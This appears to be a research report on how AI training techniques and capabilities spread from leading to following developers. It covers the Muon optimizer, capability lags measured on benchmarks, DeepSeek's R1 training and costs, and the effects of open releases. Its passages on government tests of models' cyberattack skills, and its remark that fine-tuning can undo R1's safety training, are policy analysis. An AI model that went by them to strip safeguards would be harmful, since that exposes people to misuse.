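Researchers had already tried equalizing updates in this way in 2015 and 2022, but their calculations were slower and their work had little influence. Jordan posted his version in October 2024. That month it set a record in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, beating the previous time by a factor of 1.35. Papers on new optimizers often compare them with a badly tuned AdamW. The contest made this result unusually credible because anyone who could tune AdamW better was free to take the record back. Jordan, Jin and colleagues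 (2024) published the code in *Muon* and reported a gain of more than 30 percent in sample efficiency, for less than 3 percent more time per step. They had tested the optimizer on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody knew whether it would work on much larger ones.

Moonshot found at first that Muon's advantage over AdamW faded as models and training runs grew, because some parameters became too large. Weight decay solved this, and rescaling the updates to suit matrices of different shapes made training more stable. Liu and colleagues report that with both changes, Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's training compute to reach the same loss. They also used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with about 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. In a comparison after 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight scored 37.2 on a coding test, while a version trained with AdamW scored 29.3.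 The two were nearly tied on MMLU, at 60.4 and 60.2, and Moonlight did slightly worse on a reasoning test. Moonshot released the code and the model in February 2025, four months after Jordan's post.

Some researchers still doubted that Muon would suit the largest models. *Dion* (2025) estimates that in a training run the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, existing code would have spent about 24 seconds per step on Muon's extra calculations because chips repeated one another's work. Better software seems to have removed most of this delay. In NVIDIA's tests on a model with K2's design, the chips' useful output was only about 2 percent lower with Muon than with AdamW.

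Moonshot found another fault while scaling up to K2. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the scores that determine how much attention each token receives rose above 1,000, which can ruin a training run. Moonshot added a step called QK-Clip that shrinks the responsible parameters whenever a score passes 100, and then trained K2 without any sudden jumps in the loss.

About two weeks after K2, Zhipu released GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model that also uses Muon. Zhipu had trained it on 22 trillion tokens, so it must have chosen Muon months earlier, presumably after seeing Moonlight or the original posts. DeepSeek followed in April 2026 with the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro. According to an engineer's notes, *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (jianyuh, 2026), DeepSeek applied the polynomial ten times, with gentler coefficients for the last two, and left out QK-Clip because another part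 of its design already kept the scores under control. Moonshot and DeepSeek both had to adapt the method to their own models, as breeders did with hybrid corn.

Estimates of Muon's saving vary almost as much as estimates of algorithmic progress as a whole. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needs only 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW, and that this advantage holds or grows as developers process more text per step. A later paper, *Muon* (2025), tested it together with latent attention and mixture of experts and found a saving consistent with Moonshot's figure. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) made the largest comparison, covering mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters and about 5 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. It found that Muon matched or beat AdamW, most clearly when each step processed a lot of text.

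| Source | Models tested | Reported saving over AdamW | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan and colleagues | Up to 1.5 billion parameters | More than 30 percent better sample efficiency | About 1.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters | 48 percent less compute | 1.9 |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | Up to 4 billion parameters | 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens | 1.1 to 1.2 |
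| *Muon* (2025) | Models with latent attention and mixture of experts | 48 to 52 percent less compute | 1.9 to 2.1 |

Moonshot's own curves suggest that a twofold saving may be too high for the largest models. Liu and colleagues fit the loss as 2.506 × C^−0.052 for Muon and 2.608 × C^−0.054 for AdamW. The exponent is slightly larger for AdamW, so it slowly catches up as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives a multiplier of:

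M ≈ 2.1 × C^−0.037

C is Muon's compute, apparently in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each), since other common units give implausible losses. M is about 2 for the largest runs in the experiment but only 1.4 when extrapolated to K2, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That extrapolation covers a nearly ten-thousandfold increase in compute and uses exponents rounded to three decimals, so the result is only a reason for caution. Nobody has published an AdamW run at K2's scale for comparison.

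Other researchers are already improving on Muon. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) changes one line of code so that weight decay fades faster toward the end of training. On a model with 932 million parameters, this version reached ordinary Muon's best loss in about 30 percent fewer steps. Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, independently reported using much the same rule for its large model Inkling.

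Muon seems to help mainly when a developer uses it from the start of pre-training, so a company that only adapts other people's open-weight models gains little from it directly. When Moonshot used it to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the model scored slightly lower than with Adam, AdamW's predecessor. Such a company can still benefit by downloading a model that someone else trained with Muon.

### What the dates leave out

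Outsiders can usually date a technique only by its publication, so they underestimate the lag when a developer has already used it in secret. If a leader uses a method secretly for a year before disclosing it, and a follower adopts it nine months after the disclosure, the true lag is 21 months but the measured lag is 9. This problem probably affects Muon less than most techniques, since its inventor posted it while still developing it, but a closed laboratory could have been using something similar for years.

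Unreported adoption, by contrast, makes techniques appear to spread more slowly than they do. If a closed laboratory picks up a published method after three months and never mentions it, the first recorded adoption will be by the next developer that reports using it, perhaps a year later. Mixture of experts is a likely example. Press reports in 2023 described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, but OpenAI's report on the model doesn't disclose its architecture, so GPT-4 is missing from the usual histories of the technique.

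Release dates add a smaller error, because a developer chooses its methods well before it releases the model. Meta trained the Llama 2 family between January and July 2023 and may have chosen grouped-query attention before Google published its paper on the method. The two-month lag in the table could reflect parallel work or private contact between researchers.

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Unreported adoption most affects the lags between the leading American companies, which could well be shorter than those in the table. Secret first use most affects followers who rely on public documents, whose true lag behind the leaders is probably longer than the table shows. Apte finds that every open frontier mixture-of-experts model since 2025 with a disclosed recipe uses Muon, but the three models compared in detail all come from Chinese companies. This finding is not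 evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use.

### Do leading laboratories publish less?

Developers clearly publish less than they used to about how they train their best models. OpenAI gave the number of parameters, the training data and the compute for GPT-3 in its 2020 paper. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it gave none of these, citing competition and safety. Google was similarly open about its PaLM model in 2022, but in its first report on Gemini, at the end of 2023, it left out the size of the main models and the amount of training data.

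There is also some evidence that developers deliberately delay publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. Based on the table's figures, a six-month delay would lengthen the typical wait for a second developer by about half, if that developer had no other way to learn about the technique.

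The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, also suggests that developers are disclosing less. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This is less reliable evidence about training methods, because the researchers changed the criteria between the two editions and the index covers much else, including labor practices and how people use the models.

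Other developers have partly made up for the leaders publishing less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu describe their training in detail, and Nvidia, which sells more chips when more companies can train models, publishes methods and code. Of the techniques in the table, the three that DeepMind and Google introduced all date from 2023 or earlier. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, and an independent researcher introduced Muon. Followers can still learn a great deal from public documents, but they increasingly learn from other followers. They learn the leaders' newest methods mainly by hiring the leaders' staff or rediscovering the methods themselves.

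## How far behind the leaders are other developers?

Closed laboratories rarely reveal when they start using a technique, but anyone can test their models once the models go on sale. Researchers therefore know much more about capability lags than about technique lags. A capability lag is the time between a leader's model reaching a score and a follower's model matching it. Most published figures compare closed models with open-weight ones, because closed models have usually led and the best open ones come from followers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

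### How to measure a capability lag

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag as the time since a leading model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before the release.

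The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although its score hadn't changed. Lags at release therefore measure followers when they are closest to the leaders. Raschka's other figures for the lag at release are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

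A follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models, so its lag can be measured from the release of either one. The blogger scaling01 (2026) gives both figures in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks in much the same way as the Rosetta Stone paper, Kimi K3 scored between two OpenAI models released 5.3 and 4.4 months before it.

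Scores are also noisy, so the estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no leading model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, but it would be six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

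All these figures measure past lags. A regulator may care more about how long followers will take to match today's best model, which requires a forecast. In July 2026 scaling01 extended the trend lines for American and Chinese models on the ECI. By those lines, Chinese models were six months behind, but would need 11 months from the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to match it. The second figure is larger because the Chinese trend line is less steep.

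### Results from 2026

General indexes rely heavily on public benchmarks, which developers can train for. Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the nine use questions that are not public. CAISI later published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking skill. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model must break into by itself.

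In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarize results from the cyber version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly appears in its list of research, *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, on the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person.

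| Source | What it measures | Follower | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability (ECI) | Best open-weight model each day | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General capability (Progress Index) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General capability (Progress Index) | Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |
| CAISI | Five fields, including private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 8 months |
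| CAISI | Overall capability on its tests | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Open models | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Open-weight models | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber skills (Cyber ECI) | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

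Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about as good as models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, but on CAISI's tests it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. V4 Pro matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics contests, but scored 44 percent to Opus's 60 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, although Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of two later Opus models.

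CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick ones that made V4 Pro look bad. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's own technical paper puts V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, a wider gap than one would infer from DeepSeek's benchmark scores.

Some followers are neither Chinese nor developers of open models. Mantell and Stewart report that Google publicly released its closed model Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with an ECI score of 166. That tied Claude Fable 5.1, released six weeks earlier, while the leaders stood at 169. The lag between open and closed models therefore combines at least two effects, that of being a follower and that of who chooses to publish their models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The average lag for open models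 is shorter, partly because Meta, an American company, used to make the best ones.

### Kimi K3 and the choice of test

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in tests of front-end coding, the building of web pages. The claim was true of that skill. On other measures K3's lag ranged from weeks to more than half a year:

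| Measure | K3's position |
|---|---|
| Front-end coding | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days behind when its weights came out |
| ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind (preliminary score) |
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Still below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old |

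By scaling01's count, the Intelligence Index gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, and Moonshot had concentrated on much the same skills. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, 20 covered coding or agents, and none covered cybersecurity. scaling01 regards the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as the better measure of general capability. The ECI does seem better for judging who could build a dangerous model, although a buyer might reasonably prefer the Intelligence Index.

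K3 did worst on cyberattack tasks, which would worry a regulator most. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The testers treated these results as preliminary because they could run only a few tests on Moonshot's servers before the model's weights came out.

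### Is the gap closing?

AISI has the best evidence that the gap is narrowing. The open models it tested through most of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders on cyber skills, compared with 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months earlier. In simulated networks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, one of the models AISI had matched it to.

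But the models that GLM-5.2 matched date from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat those jumps. By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the Cyber ECI, close to GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165, but the leaders had reached 171.

AISI's result in July and Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months in October measure the cyber gap from different dates, so they don't show that the gap grew again. AISI counted back from each open model's release, while Epoch AI apparently counted back from its analysis in mid-October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for at least eight weeks. Subtracting those weeks leaves a lag at release of no more than four to five months, which is within AISI's range.

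In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) from the research firm SemiAnalysis make a broader case that the gap is shrinking. They argue that a single trend line through several years of benchmarks would mislead, because each benchmark stops being informative once most models do well on it. They instead divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and test each period's models on that period's benchmarks. In each period, a closed laboratory jumps ahead, others work out how it did so, and the gap closes. Cloutier and colleagues find that in each new period, open models have taken half as long as in the one before to match that period's first closed model.

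That finding is compatible with a steady lag. The first reasoning model was soon out of date, so a developer that matched it quickly could still be behind the leader at the time. Three periods also allow only two comparisons, and the result depends on where each period begins and which models represent it. The cycle itself is more convincing because it fits the history of open models. They briefly caught up with the best closed model in 2024, when Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fell behind again when OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

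Averages over longer periods show little change. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the gap, for January 2023 to October 2025, was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Its 2026 estimate of four months is well inside that interval, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two, so the difference is not evidence that the gap has grown. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concluded from outside data that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. The Council on Foreign Relations saw no sign of narrowing in DeepSeek V4 and thought the gap might be widening.

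Mozilla's figures, by contrast, suggest that open models are catching up. The length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the backward-looking lag would shrink by about five months a year, and open models would draw level in less than a year. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and small errors in either doubling time would change this result a lot.

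The gap looks larger on practical work than on most indexes. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with those, according to Mantell and Stewart. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, concedes that Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points on expert knowledge work. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63 percent of the time. Neither result is expressed as a lag in months, so they can't show whether the practical gap is growing.

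Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that claims that open models are closer than ever recur every four to six months. One would expect this if the lag falls with each major release and then grows until the next, since commentators write about it mostly when a new model comes out. Overall, the evidence fits a fluctuating lag of roughly three to eight months on broad tests, with some narrowing on cyber skills and no clear trend in general capability.

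### Models that outsiders cannot test

Lags measured from a leader's public release of a model are probably too short, because the leader may have had the model for months by then. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01. Anthropic announced it on April 7 for use in a restricted project, and released Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, in June. If the February version was as good as the final one, dating the capability from Fable 5's release would put it about three and a half months late.

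Followers also take time to release a finished model, so the error is the difference between their delay and the leader's. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing adds about a month to American companies' delay. The error grows when a leader keeps its best model for itself or for chosen customers. A follower can then appear to catch up because the leader has stopped releasing, and scaling01 explains much of K3's apparent success this way.

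### Why a capability lag is not a technique lag

A follower four months behind in capability might use methods more than four months old and make up for them with more compute, or use newer methods with less compute. The relationship between the lag in capability and the lag in methods follows from the definition of effective compute.

Suppose that the leader's training compute grows at a logarithmic rate c per year and algorithmic efficiency at a rate a. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of e^(c + a) each year. At any given date the follower has 1/R of the leader's compute and uses the methods that the leader used L years earlier. Its effective compute is therefore lower than the leader's by a factor of R × e^(aL). Going back T years lowers the leader's own effective compute by a factor of e^((c + a)T). The follower's new model matches the leader's old one when these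 factors are equal. Taking logarithms gives:

(c + a) × T = ln R + a × L

T is the capability lag, L the technique lag and R the compute ratio. Rearranging gives the technique lag:

L = [(c + a) × T − ln R] / a

With Epoch AI's capability lag of four months, T is 1/3. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, then c = ln 4 = 1.39 and a = ln 3 = 1.10, so (c + a) × T is 0.83. If the leader and follower have equal compute, ln R is zero and L is 0.83 / 1.10 = 0.75 years, or about 9 months. The technique lag is longer than the capability lag here because the follower has more compute than the leader had four months ago, which makes up for its older methods.

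With half the leader's compute, ln R is 0.69 and L falls to about 1.5 months. With a tenth, ln R is 2.30 and L is −16 months. The same growth rates give the following technique lags for other capability lags:

| Capability lag | Equal compute | Half the compute | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's) | 4.5 months | −3 months | −21 months |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 9 months | 1.5 months | −16 months |
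| 8 months (CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 18 months | 10.5 months | −7 months |

A negative technique lag means that the follower gets more capability from each operation than the leader does at the same date. In the four-month case, a follower with a tenth of the compute must be about 4.4 times as efficient as the leader. It may have better methods, or it may be training on the leader's outputs. It could also have tuned its model to the benchmarks, in which case the true capability lag is longer than four months.

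The tenfold case may be close to reality. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It reviews patchy evidence that distillation can cut compute needs several-fold, and concludes that this is probably not enough to cancel a tenfold disadvantage. It also argues that followers are unlikely to invent better methods faster than leaders, who can afford more experiments and higher salaries. But to stay four months behind, a follower has to make up only a factor of 4.4, which several-fold savings from distillation could cover.

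Epoch AI also points out that a follower who understood a new model's methods on release day would still have to train a model with them, which might take three months. A two-month lag is too short for that, so Moonshot must have built most of K3.1 Pro with methods it had before Fable 5.1 appeared, though it could have used Fable's outputs late in training.

The formula becomes simpler when researchers know the compute of two models with the same capability. If the leader's earlier model used r times as much compute as the follower's later one, then:

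L = T − (ln r) / a

This version doesn't require the growth rate of the leader's compute. CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so r is about 6.8. L is then about −12 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about −1.5 months if it improves tenfold. V4 Pro seems to have been at least as efficient as OpenAI's models of the same date, but the size of its advantage depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of progress.

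These inputs are illustrative, and the formula assumes that the follower's compute and methods trail the leader's by constant amounts. To measure a real technique lag, researchers would need to know how much compute each developer used in its final training run and when the leader's model first reached the score internally. They would also need scores from tests that neither developer had trained for, and a record of how much of the follower's data came from other companies' models. The budgets behind the tenfold ratio include experiments and serving customers, so they are a poor substitute for the compute of a single run. Epoch AI labels even its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative.

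## How do open releases change the lag?

An open release can include any combination of the model's weights (the trained parameters), a technical report, the training code, and the training data. Weights mostly shorten the capability lag, while reports and code mostly shorten the technique lag. Few developers publish all four. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025 and probably the most influential open release so far, came with weights and a detailed report but no training code or data.

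### What each part of a release transfers

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets its capabilities the same day without a new training run, so the capability lag for that model falls to almost nothing. They still need hardware to run it. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of eight H100 chips. A company that only downloads weights also learns little about training, and will be behind again when the next closed model comes out.

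Followers can also use open weights as a teacher for distillation. Unlike with a closed model, the developer can't cut off access, and followers can see the probability of every possible next token, not just the token the model output. Thinking Machines Lab reportedly trained its open model Inkling partly on the outputs of an older Kimi model, so American developers seem to learn from Chinese models too.

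Some developers make new models from existing weights without any training. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes "Chimera" models, which combine the parameters of existing DeepSeek models. This works only for models with matching architectures, and DeepSeek released six of these between December 2024 and May 2025.

| Published | What another developer gets | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
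| Weights | A finished capability, a base for further training and a teacher | Find hardware to run the model |
| Technical report | A recipe that worked at full scale | Write the code, collect data, tune the settings and pay for a training run |
| Training code | A working version of the methods | Adapt it to its own chips and data, and pay for a training run |
| Training data | Text that is expensive to filter or generate | Pay for a training run |

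A good report shortens the capability lag by less than it shortens the technique lag, because the follower still has to wait for the compute. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, as in the earlier example. If a report cuts the follower's technique lag by six months and the follower's share of the leader's compute stays the same, its capability lag falls by 6 × ln 3 / (ln 4 + ln 3), or about 2.7 months.

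### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3's base, a month later. V3 improved on known methods. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces its mixture-of-experts design through Google's GShard (2020), Mistral's Mixtral and DeepSeek's own January 2024 paper, and concludes that the architecture was not a sudden development.

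The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of R1 until September 2025, and it now appears in the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Both figures assume a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
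| V3 training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Generating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

These costs cover only the final training runs. DeepSeek excludes its earlier research and test runs from the V3 figure. Before training R1, it tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, and it gives no price for that work. The costs also exclude salaries. The 5,000 hours for V3's post-training are misleading because DeepSeek taught V3 to reason by distilling an early R1-type model, and V3's total excludes the cost of training that model.

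The pre-training figure itself is credible. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second could perform at most 9.5 × 10^24 in 2.664 million chip-hours. DeepSeek would therefore have achieved about 35 percent of that peak, which is plausible for a run of this kind.

### How R1's training works

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program checks them against the known solution. Ignoring an equally weighted reward for correct formatting, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The program then converts each reward r into an advantage A by comparing it with the others in the group:

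A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO uses less memory and compute than PPO, the usual alternative, which needs a second model of similar size to predict the rewards.

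Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer and more often included checks of its own work. But they were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions. It retrained the base model on these and 200,000 other examples, then finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include R1, explains that the first round used only rule-based rewards because the new reasoning skills were still fragile. Rewards based on human preferences came in the second round.

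The whole process took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of what V3 took. Any developer with a base model as good as V3 could now hope to add reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars, plus the cost of getting the recipe to work.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI had announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, but it did not publish the details of the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. R1 followed 130 days later.

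In DeepSeek's comparison with the December version of o1, R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME to o1's 79.2, and the two were close in programming contests. R1 scored lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5 percent to 75.7) and much lower on short factual questions (30.1 percent to 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

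| Developer | Reasoning model | Released | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | 2 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 2.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | 4 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5.5 |

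R1's publication can't explain the early spread of reasoning models. Alibaba and Google released theirs before R1, Moonshot released its own on the same day, and xAI and Anthropic followed so soon that they must have started work before R1 came out. These developers either worked out the method independently or learned about it privately. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes DeepSeek as extremely quick to pivot to reasoning models, beating many American companies to a release.

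The report helped everyone else much more. Within days, a group at Berkeley had used the approach to teach a small model an arithmetic game for about $30. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University had more trouble at larger scale. Their first attempt with GRPO on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 30 percent on AIME, although DeepSeek had reported 47 percent for the same base model. Even with DeepSeek's detailed report, this well-equipped team needed about two months and four changes to reach 50 percent, in March 2025. One change was to skip questions that the model always or never answered correctly, because they provide no training signal under GRPO. The team then published its code and data.

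Distillation was quicker than reinforcement learning and worked better. On the day it released R1, DeepSeek also released six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, that it had trained on R1's 800,000 examples. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 percent on AIME, far above what reinforcement learning alone had achieved with a base model of that size. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, so two or three passes through them would take roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what Alibaba had used to pre-train the base model.

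A published model can also take time to attract attention. V3's weights and report were available in December 2024, but Raschka notes that V3 became widely known and used only after R1 came out.

### What open developers take from one another

Moonshot based Kimi K2 on V3's design, and the two developers have since borrowed from each other. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 uses essentially the same compressed form of mixture of experts as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It also uses DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers and Moonshot's own Kimi Delta Attention in the other 69. For K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, Moonshot upgraded the 24 layers to DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which each token draws on at most 2,048 earlier positions. DeepSeek had introduced that technique about 13 months earlier.

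Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines techniques from Moonshot and DeepSeek. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, 34 of its layers use Moonshot's attention mechanism and 11 use DeepSeek's, and it passes information between layers with a method from DeepSeek V4. SGLang's guide to running the model, *GLM 5.3 Flash*, lists the same components. In *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Z.ai describes the model as the first open frontier model to combine sparse and linear attention. Z.ai released the weights in turn, so Moonshot and DeepSeek can study how well the combination works.

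Most of these components make models cheaper to run, especially on long documents, but do little to reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. This exchange therefore affects compute thresholds less than its volume suggests. One of K3's new features raises training cost by about 4 percent for a small but consistent improvement in loss.

Amazon's most obvious contribution is a finished model, Ergo, whose weights it released on December 1, 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 74.2 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, ahead of Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which were kept out of the training data, Ergo scored 65.4, above K3.1 Pro at 58.6 but well below Opus 5.5 at 85.3. These private results suggest that downloading Ergo closes less of the gap than the public benchmark implies.

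Developers of closed models use published methods too. In June 2025 the French company Mistral reported training Magistral Medium, a reasoning model whose weights it kept private, with a modified version of GRPO that included one of ByteDance's changes. That was less than five months after R1 and less than three months after ByteDance's paper. There is much less evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they would have little reason to ignore a published method that worked, and they have more chips than most followers, so they could test it sooner.

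### Arguments about openness

The main objection to open releases is that they erode leads that might otherwise give governments and developers time to prepare for a dangerous capability. Releasing weights makes the loss permanent, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Safeguards are also easy to remove. DeepSeek acknowledges in its *DeepSeek-R1* report that further fine-tuning could undo R1's safety training. DeepSeek also rates the model's safety as moderate on its own and better with a separate filtering system, but anyone running the weights can leave the filter out.

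Published methods threaten a developer's lead less than published weights do. The leader can also use a method that a follower publishes, and if both halve their compute needs, the ratio between them stays the same. Published weights benefit people who could never afford to train such a model.

A single open release matters less when similar open models are available. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists ten main open-weight releases between January 27 and February 17, 2026. If one of those developers had kept its model private, most users could have switched to another. Users would have more trouble replacing a model that was well ahead of the other open ones, and they couldn't replace one with a capability that no other open model had.

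Open releases help regulators see how much compute efficient training takes. Anyone can check V3's compute from its published size, token count and chip-hours, whereas outside estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about 60. A regulator who knew only the closed models of 2024 might have concluded that a GPT-4o-class model needed well over 10^25 operations, but V3 reached that level with a third of 10^25. This benefit comes mostly from the technical report, so a developer could publish the figures without releasing the weights, or give them to the regulator in confidence.

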